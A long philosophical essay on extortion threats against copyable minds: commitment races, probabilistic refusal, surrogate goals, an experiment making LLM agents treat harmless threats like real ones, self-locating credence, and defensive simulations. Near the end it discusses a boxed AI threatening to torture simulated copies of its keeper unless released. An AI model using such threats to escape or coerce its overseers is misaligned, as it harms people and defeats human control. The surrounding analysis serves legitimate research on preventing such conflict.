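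Other attackers don't model their targets at all. MacAskill describes a predictor who relies on nationality because Scots and English people tend to choose differently. Similarly, a thief might threaten a bank engineer because most bank engineers give in. His forecast doesn't depend on how she reasons, so on MacAskill's reading of FDT, she should make the same choice under FDT as under CDT.

Demski replies that there may still be a partial connection. If a tenth of bank engineers reason as the engineer does, then by refusing she also chooses for them, and the share who give in may fall by up to ten percentage points. That might be enough to make the thief look for other victims. If it isn't, and nobody else will learn what she did, even a follower of FDT should send him the password.

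## The view that refusal needs a fallback for threats made anyway

Even if the engineer has a firm policy of refusing, a thief may threaten her anyway. If she then refuses and he tortures fifty copies of her, neither of them gains anything. Some writers accept the case for refusing but want to make this outcome rarer or less terrible. One proposal is to give in occasionally, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile. Another is to give attackers something harmless to threaten instead.

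### How a refuser comes to face a threat

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described how someone could threaten a committed refuser by accident. Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and has made himself always carry out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other man frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the bomber briefly forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this particular threat.

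Attackers can also have reasons to threaten a known refuser. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion profitable, points out that someone who carries out a threat may become more feared, and that his later threats will be more credible. A thief planning to rob twenty banks, for example, might torture copies of the first bank's engineer to frighten the engineers at the other nineteen. The essay suggests that carrying out a threat usually does the attacker more harm than good, but calls the matter far from clear.

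Or he may bind himself to the threat before he knows how she will respond. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents can end up competing to do this. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

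Kokotajlo's argument is about agents who choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents give in to anyone who has already committed, and they threaten anyone they expect to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done. The order in which they learn things matters, regardless of clock time.

The thief has a good reason to give up if he tests a copy from his snapshot and sees it refuse. But if he expects most people to yield to an attacker who can't back down, he may prefer not to run the test. Instead, he writes a program that will torture the copies unless the password arrives, destroys his means of stopping it, and only then contacts the engineer, so that he learns of any refusal too late to be deterred by it.

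The race also rewards people for committing before they have thought properly. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of a fair request, so when they meet years later they go to war. He thinks AIs could make such commitments more easily than humans, because they could alter their own code. A copyable mind might be able to do the same, provided nobody could restore it from an earlier snapshot.

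One reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, so a driver can protect himself with a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment, since it binds the driver to act on what he already believes. The engineer could have a colleague delete her messages unread. A thief who knew this would have no reason to write to her, but one who didn't know might torture the copies while he waited for an answer.

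Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He argues that a capable agent would respond to an unfair demand in the same way whether or not the other side had committed first, and would choose a response that left the other side no better off for making the demand. Nobody would then gain by committing early.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably manage this, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people actually build would. Other readers doubted that it worked even between ideal agents. If a target can punish anyone who demands more than she thinks fair, an attacker can punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his, to give targets a reason to adopt his. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to deal with such an attacker on those terms, so the attacker would gain nothing,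 but his critic pointed out that the refuser would lose too.

Yudkowsky later said that he had been describing properties a solution should have, and that he couldn't derive one from first principles. Anthony DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he wrote that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but that the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

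### Giving in too rarely to reward attackers

Yudkowsky proposes giving in with a carefully chosen probability, and Mikhail Samin has worked out this response for several games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gives proposers a reason to offer an even split, but she gets nothing whenever somebody offers $4.

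Samin's responder accepts $4 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so he averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to offer an even split. She averages about $3.33. The same method works for worse offers:

| Offer to the responder | Proposer would keep | Accept slightly less often than | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
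| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

In every row, the proposer averages just under $5. Yudkowsky would go a little further below the limit as offers get worse, so that a greedier proposer always does slightly worse. Two people who honestly disagree about what is fair still make a deal most of the time under this rule, which he doesn't mean as retaliation. A proposer who has committed to offering $4 gets the same response as one who offers it without committing, so he gains nothing by moving first.

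In Samin's version of chicken, both drivers lose 100 if they crash and get 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which Samin treats as the fair result. If one driver throws out his steering wheel instead, Samin would have the other swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than he would have got from the coin. The other driver loses 3.97 on average. He would lose 100 if he never swerved and only 1 if he always did, but always swerving would make throwing out the wheel a winning move.

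The method works so well in chicken because the committed driver loses 100 in a crash, so even a 3% risk of one deters him. A thief may spend very little to torture copies. Suppose the password is worth $1,000,000 to him and tormenting fifty copies costs $10,000 in computing. He breaks even if the engineer gives in about 1% of the time, so she would have to refuse at least 99% of threats, and the copies would suffer almost as often as if she always refused. If the computing cost only $100, she could safely give in to about one threat in 10,000. If carrying out the threat also exposed him to a risk of prison that he would pay $1,000,000 to avoid, she could give in almost half the time.

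A thief with a snapshot can also rerun a random choice until the copy complies. Random compliance is therefore safe only when he wants something that the original alone can provide, such as her approval for a payment.

She may also not know what the threat costs him or what he would gain. Samin advises her to refuse outright if she knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs, and if she knows a little, to give in only at a rate she is certain won't reward him. Suppose she thinks the password is worth between $200,000 and $1,000,000 to the thief, and that carrying out the threat would cost him between $10,000 and $100,000. The rate of giving in at which he breaks even could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%, so she has to stay below 1%. An attacker who conceals his costs therefore makes her refuse more often, which protects other targets but not her copies.

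Samin applies the rule even to an opponent whose behaviour looks completely fixed, whom he compares to a stone with "Threat" written on it. A reader objected that any driver would swerve to avoid a boulder, which gives attackers a reason to pass themselves off as boulders. Samin replied that drivers should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody put there because drivers swerve. Another reader said that companies already do something similar when they send an angry customer to staff who have no authority to offer anything. The engineer would have to find out who sent the messenger, and she may not be able to.

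### Giving attackers something harmless to threaten

A different fallback is a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless to lose and that attackers can threaten in place of what the target really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

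In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still hand over the money, because the sphere horrifies her. But if she refuses and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

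The surrogate is meant to prevent torture when Alice refuses, not to make her better at resisting extortion. Suppose attackers threaten her a thousand times, each time saying they will torture fifty copies, and she gives in nine times out of ten. Without a surrogate, she surrenders 900 times and the attackers torture 5,000 copies over the 100 refusals. With a surrogate that works perfectly, she still surrenders 900 times, but they torture nobody.

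This works only under several conditions. The surrogate shouldn't disturb the rest of Alice's life, which is why Baumann chose something that almost never occurs. She could even object to the sphere only when somebody makes it to pressure her. It should also be hard for Bob to threaten her life and the surrogate together, and he should be able to raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere, without adding a death threat.

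Bob also has to believe that Alice's values have changed. Once they have, she has a reason to hide the change, because Bob won't threaten a goal he doesn't know about. Baumann therefore suggests that she announce the change before making it.

Finally, the change should make threatening her neither more nor less attractive. If the surrogate is easier to threaten than her life, perhaps because death threats are illegal and threats involving platinum spheres are not, she will attract more extortion. If it makes extortion less profitable, attackers may want to punish people for adopting surrogates by harming what those people originally cared about. Baumann thinks a firm precommitment to refuse carries the same risk.

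### A surrogate for simulated torture

The engineer could choose a program that shuffles a particular long list of numbers, contains no mind, and needs as much memory and processing time as a copy of her. She would change her values so that she dreaded an hour of this program as much as an hour of one copy being tormented. She would then consider fifty machines running it for a day as bad as fifty copies being tormented for a day.

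This surrogate meets most of Baumann's conditions. Nobody would run the program for any other reason. A thief can make his threat bigger by using more machines or running them for longer. He can't easily combine the two threats, because a machine that is shuffling numbers isn't running a copy. Both threats use the same hardware, so changes in the price of computing will affect them equally.

If the costs were exactly equal, the thief would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests making the surrogate slightly cheaper to threaten. If the engineer dreaded 99 hours of shuffling as much as 100 hours of torture, the thief would save 1% of his computing bill by leaving the copies alone.

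Being copyable makes her change of values easier to believe. Baumann expects that attackers may one day check such a change by running a faithful simulation of the target. A thief with a recent snapshot could tell a copy about the shuffling program and watch how it reacts. A backup made before the change would show him only her old values.

A more awkward problem is that the thief could easily prove he had shuffled a list, by sending her the result, whereas he has trouble proving that he is really torturing anyone. His threats would become more convincing, so she might receive more of them. She would do better to choose a program that leaves nothing he could show her.

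A surrogate also can't deflect someone who wants to hurt the copies for its own sake, or an interrogator who only lies to them. And the engineer has to be able to change what she cares about, which Baumann doubts humans could do deliberately. He thinks it is more realistic for AI systems. An emulation might manage it, but only if somebody understood her mind well enough to edit it.

### The wider class, and Kovarik's objections

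A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a wider class of arrangements, safe Pareto improvements, which includes surrogate goals. DiGiovanni informally describes these as changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, two armies could bargain exactly as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks failed. They wouldn't need to agree on a fair settlement first. The simulated soldiers couldn't be conscious, because then they would suffer in place of the real ones.

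Finding such an arrangement can be hard even when everyone is willing. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether one exists, giving efficient methods for some cases and showing that others are computationally hard.

The researcher Vojta Kovarik thinks that the main weakness lies elsewhere. For a surrogate to work fully as intended, everyone has to go on bargaining as if nobody had ever thought of surrogates. If they don't, it may still help, but less than it first seems to. He illustrates this with a merchant whose caravan has to pass some bandits. The merchant promises that his guards will respond to an unarmed demand just as they would to an armed one, so the bandits can leave their weapons at home. In each cell, the first number is what the merchant gets and the second is what the bandits get:

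| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Guards give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Guards resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the guards give in, both sides do better when the bandits come unarmed. But once the bandits are unarmed, the merchant can raise his gain from 4 to 9 by quietly telling the guards to resist. Bandits who expect this, and can visibly commit themselves first, will bring their weapons and collect 3. The betrayal can happen without anyone planning it, because merchants with bolder guards will earn more and may gradually replace the others.

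One reader replied that the merchant should also work out how his guards would respond if all bandits were armed, and promise to stick to that response. Kovarik agreed that bandits could then safely disarm, but he didn't know how anyone could make the promise credible, because a world without surrogates might differ from the real one in many other ways.

Oesterheld suggested that both sides bargain through lawyers whose contracts would pay them as if the surrogate harm were real. A lawyer would then lose money whenever an opponent carried out a harmless threat, so he would have a reason to avoid that whatever his client told him. The client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer, though Oesterheld doubted that people could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer was.

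The engineer is in much the same position as the lawyer. If she really dreads the shuffling program, learning that it is harmless gives her no reason to resist more. But the bank that employs her doesn't share her dread, so it could order her to refuse, or keep running whichever versions of her gave in least often. A thief who noticed this would go back to threatening torture.

DiGiovanni argues that the target may have to adopt the surrogate before making any other commitment about bargaining, so that whoever decides how to respond to the surrogate threat already fears it. The engineer should change her values before settling her refusal policy, and the bank should leave both decisions to her.

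Kovarik raised several other doubts. Someone with a surrogate might waste effort protecting it, for example by campaigning to ban water pistols if she had learned to fear them like guns. Two sides might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. And if the idea works, people should already be using it, which he suggested they may be doing when they have a shouting match instead of a fistfight. His "wild guess" was a 75% chance that safe Pareto improvements will turn out to restate things people already do, with similar benefits and limits.

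### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a language model can be made to treat a surrogate threat, in this case a threat to burn money, like a real one. For example, Bob might tell his AI agent to mind a rival burning $100 as much as the rival spending $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business.

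The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They asked each model about each scenario 20 times and recorded how often it gave in. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the real one.

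They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer real ones.
- **Three steps:** the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the model never sees the surrogate threat when it decides whether to give in.
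- **Three steps with a trained translator:** fine-tuning improves the model's rewriting of threats.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and plain prompting did much worse. This ranking held across the models tested, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that the models hadn't simply learned to prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Plain prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when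 they didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up.

Before testing, the researchers adjusted the models' instructions to correct two habits. Some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate trivially successful. Many gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones.

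The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, and the other models they used are about as old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment shows that a developer can make an agent respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. But it had no real attackers, so it didn't test whether an attacker would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

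### Whether probabilistic refusal makes surrogates unnecessary

In an agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers will rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The center's researchers plan to test current models for errors of this kind, study when each side would want to take part, and prepare AI systems to help with the research. So far they have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

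In the discussion of the agenda, Samin argued that none of this should be necessary. Smart agents would use his probabilistic rule, under which an attacker never gains by threatening them, so they wouldn't need to settle the details of bargaining beforehand. DiGiovanni replied that this overlooks the original problem. It would be irrational to threaten someone known to follow Samin's rule, but an attacker may have committed to the threat earlier, when he expected the target to follow a different rule.

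DiGiovanni's point seems right for threats against copies. Samin's rule sets how often the engineer gives in, but not what happens to the copies when she refuses. That leaves a 3% chance of a crash in chicken whenever the other driver has committed himself, and a 99% chance of torture against a thief with cheap computing. A surrogate could make those refusals harmless, and Baumann notes that people can combine one with any other defence against extortion.

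But a surrogate can also come too late. If the thief has set his program to torture the copies and destroyed his means of changing it before he hears about the shuffling program, he can't switch to the harmless threat. The engineer would have to make her new values known before he committed himself, and he would have to be paying attention.

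## How likely it is that the target is the copy

Dr. Evil surrenders because he thinks he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. An engineer who hears of a hundred copies may surrender because she thinks she is almost certainly one of them. Elga offered a proof that these credences are correct. Critics reject one step of it, and some doubt that a correct credence exists. People who accept Elga's conclusion face a different problem, because a target with enough computers could make copies of her own and use the same argument against the attacker.

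### Elga's proof

Elga describes three experiments on a man called Al, who knows each plan in advance. In Duplication, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and in the morning he and the copy wake up in states that neither can tell apart. In Toss and Duplication, they also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, but they copy him whatever the result, so Al should be equally confident of being Al in both experiments. Elga adds the coin because its probability is known.

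On waking in Toss and Duplication, Al could be in any of four positions, since the coin may have landed heads or tails and he may be Al or the copy. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the copy, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

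The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies the same of "tails and copy". The two tails positions are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and copy". Al's credence in being Al is 45% plus 5%, or one half.

Elga expects no one to dispute the first two claims. He defends the third with the last experiment, Coma. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the copy into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what Al learns in the third claim. Elga argues that this person should still give heads a credence of 10%, because somebody was going to wake up in this state however the coin landed, so waking up doesn't give them any evidence about the toss.

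The memories of being Al don't show the person who wakes that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, because Al could have foreseen the night before that whoever woke would have those memories. If the person treated them as proof, he would always be sure of heads, although the coin lands tails nine times out of ten. Elga also rejects the compromise view that the memories raise the credence in heads slightly above 10%.

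He then extends the proof to any two indistinguishable positions in the same world, including positions at different times. An engineer who is sure that there are a hundred copies of her can apply it to each pair, which gives her a credence of 1/101 that she is the original.

### Whether the proof is circular

Azhar and colleagues reject the third claim. They argue that waking up in Coma changes what Al knows about the coin. He no longer knows that he is Al, and he has learned that who he is now depends on how the coin landed.

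Suppose that in Toss and Duplication, for whatever reason, Al wakes up 90% confident that he is Al. His credence in "heads and Al" is 10% of 90%, or 9%. His credence in "tails and copy" is 90% of 10%, also 9%. If he then learns that one of these two is true, they are equally likely, so his credence in heads should jump from 10% to 50%. More generally, if his credence in being Al is *a*, his credence in heads becomes

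0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This equals 10% only if *a* is one half, so Elga can keep the figure at 10% in Coma only by assuming the equal credences he wants to prove. Azhar and colleagues show that if Al puts the corrected figure through Elga's derivation, he gets back whatever credence he started with.

Elga replied by email that the argument isn't circular if people accept the third claim as a premise because they find it credible in itself. Azhar and colleagues agree, but they don't find the claim credible in itself and see no reason why intelligent people should all react the same way.

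They still consider equal credence a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility. So their criticism means only that the engineer could think she is the original without contradicting herself. It doesn't give her a reason to think so. A selfish engineer who was 99% confident of being the original should surrender only if torture would be more than 99 times worse for her than giving up the password.

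Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), argue for equal credence without a coin toss. Their principle is that someone's credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on the surrounding environment. They imagine swapping Dr. Evil's laboratory on the Moon with its replica. If the two are physically identical, the swap changes nothing for either man, so each should give equal credence to being in either laboratory. This avoids the problem with Coma, but a critic of Elga's principle may reject theirs too.

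### Uncertainty that no single number measures

Weatherson thinks Al shouldn't have a precise credence. He relies on economists' distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has comparable grounds for putting a number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks that a person who may be a copy faces uncertainty, as in the nuclear case, and that ignorance alone can't justify a number precise enough to act on.

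He would represent Al's opinion on whether he is Al or the copy by a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. The same range applies to each possibility, so this still treats the two alike.

Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what he thinks happens in Coma. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the six horses. At first, her credence that the die landed on 2 is one in six. Then she hears that Mack has won, so the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won. She has no idea how good horse 2 is, so her credence about the die may become vague too. In Coma, the coin becomes tied to Al's identity in the same way, so his credence in heads may spread from 10% into a range. Weatherson denies that having no reason to raise or lower this credence gives Al a reason to keep it at 10%.

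He also argues that if there could be infinitely many copies, equal credence violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose Dr. Evil makes endless duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on. She can't give each number the same positive credence, because the total would exceed 1, so she must give each zero. Yet she is certain that she has some number, so her credences should add up to 1.

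Dr. Evil then makes all the duplicates immortal and wipes their memories every fifty years. Each has her serial number on her left leg and the number of wipes so far on her right, in ink she can't see. If Morgan learned that the number on her left leg was 57, she would be certain that the right one was larger, because only 58 possible numbers are 57 or lower and infinitely many are higher. The same would be true of any number on her left leg. But if she learned the number on her right leg first, she would be certain that the left one was larger. She can work all this out before learning either number.

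The mere possibility of infinitely many copies can cause similar trouble. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again. On a 6 he tortures both duplicates, and on any other number he releases them, makes two duplicates of each and continues in the same way. Odysseus calculates from the die that his chance of torture is one in six. But whenever the process ends, more than half of all the Odysseuses have been tortured (one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven and so on). Under equal credence, his chance of torture seems to be above one half.

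Weatherson doesn't claim that these cases refute Elga's principle. Anyone willing to give up countable additivity can keep the principle. An engineer can also avoid the conflict if she knows an upper limit on how many copies the thief's hardware could run, since the conflict doesn't arise when the number of copies is bounded.

Elga also assumes that two people have the same evidence whenever everything seems the same to them. The philosopher Timothy Williamson ties evidence to knowledge instead. On his view, an engineer who really sees her office may have evidence that a copy in a simulated office lacks, and that evidence may rule out her being the copy. Weatherson doesn't rely on this argument, because Elga would reject it. The argument would also be dangerous for a copy to follow, because the copy would feel just as entitled to conclude that it wasn't one and would be tortured for acting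 on that conclusion.

### What a range of credences means for the decision

If there is one copy and the engineer is selfish, surrendering is better for her when *c* × *T* is greater than (1 − *c*) × *L*, where *c* is her credence that she is the copy, *T* is the harm of torture, and *L* is the original's loss from surrendering. If *c* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is better across the whole range only when *T* is more than four times *L*, and refusing is better across the whole range only when *T* is less than a quarter of *L*.

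| Harm from torture | With a credence of 0.5 | With a range of 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter of *L* | Refuse | Refuse |
| Between a quarter of *L* and *L* | Refuse | No clear answer |
| Between *L* and four times *L* | Surrender | No clear answer |
| More than four times *L* | Surrender | Surrender |

In the middle rows, the engineer needs a further rule. A cautious rule is to choose the act whose worst average loss is smallest. The worst average loss is 0.8*L* if she surrenders and 0.8*T* if she refuses, so under this rule she should surrender when *T* is greater than *L*, as she would with a credence of 0.5. With one copy, replacing that credence with a range symmetrical around it may therefore make no difference to her choice.

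Weatherson's version of symmetry can make a large difference when there are many copies. It requires only that if an engineer allows for an 80% chance of being one instance, she also allows for an 80% chance of being any other. If she knew of a million copies, she could therefore still allow for an 80% chance that she was the original, instead of about one in a million. If *L* is 1,000,000 and *T* is 50,000, her worst average loss is then 800,000 from surrendering and at most 50,000 from refusing, so she should refuse under the cautious rule, although she should surrender if she gives every instance equal credence.

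So a thief who adds copies gains nothing against this engineer. But Weatherson doesn't recommend any particular range for such a case, and it is hard to believe that learning of a million copies should leave her highest estimate unchanged.

### Whether there is a right answer

*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) goes further than Weatherson and argues that reason doesn't fix even a range of probabilities. Someone who wakes up and wonders what time it is should base her estimate on what she knows about the biological processes that determined when she woke. But no process put the engineer in the bank instead of the thief's machine. There is an original and a copy, and Adlam thinks that nothing further happened to decide which of them is "me".

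For this reason, Adlam also rejects the step from Coma to Toss and Duplication. In Coma, a coin toss decides who wakes up, so the person who wakes is uncertain about an ordinary physical event. In Toss and Duplication, both people wake up, and they may know every physical fact and still not know who they are.

Adlam thinks such credences really reflect how much people care about each copy. In an example adapted from the philosopher David Albert, researchers make five copies of someone, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to its number for a year while it lies in a coma. Each copy then bets on which number it has. If the copies want the largest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about each copy's winnings in proportion to its body mass, they should all bet on 10. Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* (2026)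 describes a similar choice with seven duplicates whose hair is dyed different colours. Someone who learns that the red-haired one will soon die may reasonably bet to benefit only the others.

On this view, an engineer who cares equally about every instance will act as if she were equally likely to be any of them, and one who cares mostly about the instance in the bank will act as if she were probably in the bank. Armstrong's work on Sleeping Beauty reaches a similar conclusion. The view works well for bets, where an agent can choose whose winnings to count, but it is less convincing about pain. A frightened engineer wants to know whether *she* is about to be tortured, and deciding to care more about the instance in the bank won't make her any safer if she is in the thief's machine.

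### Doubting that any copies exist

Elga's principle covers only positions in the same world, and most people believe that their world contains no brain in a vat with the same experiences as theirs. The principle therefore doesn't require them to be 50% confident that they are such a brain. Elga contrasts this with a story told by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their program is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He has good evidence that the brains exist in his own world, so he should seriously wonder whether he is one.

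The engineer has only the thief's word that he is running copies, so she first has to decide how likely that is. She then applies the principle only to that probability, dividing it equally among the original and the copies.

People disagree about whether the target should think a scenario more likely because it contains more copies of him. Cooper and colleagues consider a player who faces a predictor that either tosses a coin or simulates him, each with probability 1/2. Under a rule called halfing, he keeps those probabilities and splits the simulation scenario's 1/2 equally between being the original and being the simulation, so his credence in being the simulation is 1/4. The rival rule gives more weight to a world with more observers in the player's position, which raises that credence to 1/3.

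The gap between halfing and the rival rule grows quickly with the number of copies. If the engineer initially gives the thief's story a probability *h*, and his story involves *N* copies, her credence that she is a copy is *hN*/(*N* + 1) under halfing and *hN*/(1 + *hN*) under the rival rule. If she initially gives a 1% chance to a story involving a thousand copies, her credence is about 1% under halfing and 91% under the rival rule.

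*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) points out that the indifference principle alone doesn't justify treating all three of Sleeping Beauty's possible awakenings alike, since they don't all belong to one world. Elga has a further argument for giving each a credence of one third. Suppose an engineer reasoned similarly about copies, and the thief claimed to have made a billion of her. Even if she started by giving his story a one-in-a-million chance of being true, she would end up 99.9% sure that she was one of the copies. She could avoid this only by treating claims of more copies as much less likely, which is reasonable up to a point, because a billion copies need a lot of hardware.

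### The brain race

Elga is uncomfortable with his own conclusion partly because it gives Dr. Evil a defence. If Dr. Evil had hundreds of matching brains in his battlestation, all due to be tortured if they surrendered, he should think that he is probably one of them and refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains that suffer for refusing, and he could respond with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race".

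A referee objected that Dr. Evil believes the brains exist only because he remembers installing them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is not a brain in a vat. Elga replies that this memory, like Dr. Evil's childhood memories, could be in the mind of either Dr. Evil or one of the brains.

Weatherson noticed that Dr. Evil might have an easier way to avoid Elga's conclusion. As Elga words it, the principle compares only completely specific positions, down to every physical detail. If Dr. Evil heard of a new element without learning its half-life, each exact half-life would have zero probability, and so would every completely specific position. All these positions would then have equal credence, so he could satisfy the principle while being certain he was on the Moon. Weatherson rules this out with a stronger version of the principle, which he thinks Elga should accept.

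One reader of Armstrong's story proposed a similar defence for the keeper, using rewards. The boxed AI can run only as many copies as fit in its box. The keeper could resolve that if he ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will have it use much of a galaxy to run copies of him facing the same threat. Every copy that refuses would get a surprise party and a blissful life. When the boxed AI makes its threat, he should then think that refusing is more likely to bring him the reward than torture.

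Copies that a target arranges in this way are defensive simulations. Suppose the attacker runs *N* copies that suffer *T* for refusing, and the target's side runs *M* copies that suffer *T* for surrendering. With equal credence in being each instance, the average losses are:

surrendering: (*L* + *MT*)/(*N* + *M* + 1)

refusing: *NT*/(*N* + *M* + 1)

Surrendering is better only when (*N* − *M*) × *T* is greater than *L*. If *L* is 1,000,000 and *T* is 50,000, the thief needs to run more than 20 copies beyond the bank's total. The bank therefore needs 80 copies to offset 100 of the thief's, and 999,980 to offset a million. The target's small initial advantage disappears as the numbers grow, and the side with more computing power wins.

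A bank may well have more computers than a thief, but its copies must be in the same state as the engineer, so they must see the thief's message when she does. The bank could run them alongside her and show them everything that reaches her desk, but it would have to do this every day, while the thief needs his machines only once.

The bank needs none of this if the thief's snapshot is older than the defence. Copies made from that snapshot wouldn't remember the defence, so an engineer who does remember it can tell that she isn't in his machine.

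### Whether promised simulations count

The bank could save money by promising to run the copies next year, from a snapshot taken when the message arrives. Under Elga's principle, the delay makes no difference. The engineer would have to divide her credence between today and next year, just as O'Leary has to divide his between one o'clock and two o'clock.

But she has to believe the copies will run. Once she has refused, the bank gains nothing by running them, just as the thief gains nothing by torturing a copy that has refused. For the keeper, whether the simulations exist may also depend on the choice they are meant to influence, because if he releases the boxed AI, there may never be a friendly superintelligence to run them.

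Under halfing, a larger promise can't make up for a lack of trust. Suppose the thief has a hundred copies, with *L* and *T* as before. If the bank promises enough copies, the engineer is almost certainly one of them if it keeps its word, and almost certainly one of the thief's if it doesn't. She should therefore refuse only if she is at least 44% sure that the bank will keep its word, however many copies it promises. Under the rival rule, the bank can make up for low trust by promising more copies. A promise of 8,000 copies with a 1% chance of being kept counts as much as 80 certain ones, just enough to cancel out the thief's hundred.

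Another reader pointed out that the AI could also commit to torturing people later if it got out some other way, so it wouldn't need to torture anyone while it is in the box. The keeper would then have to consider whether some other keeper might release it.

### The cost of making copies for defence

A defence that protects the password may make things worse for the copies. The thief's copies remember the bank's arrangement and reason as the engineer does, so they refuse too. If the thief keeps his word, he tortures all hundred of them, and their refusal has caused a total harm of 5,000,000 to protect a password worth 1,000,000. Without the bank's copies, the thief's copies would all have surrendered and he would have spared them. An engineer who minded each copy's pain as much as her own should want this defence only if it made the threat itself unlikely.

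A defence that is too small is also harmful. If the bank has 70 defensive copies against the thief's 100, the thief has 30 more, so every instance should surrender. The thief gets the password, and the bank then has to torture its own 70 copies or break its word.

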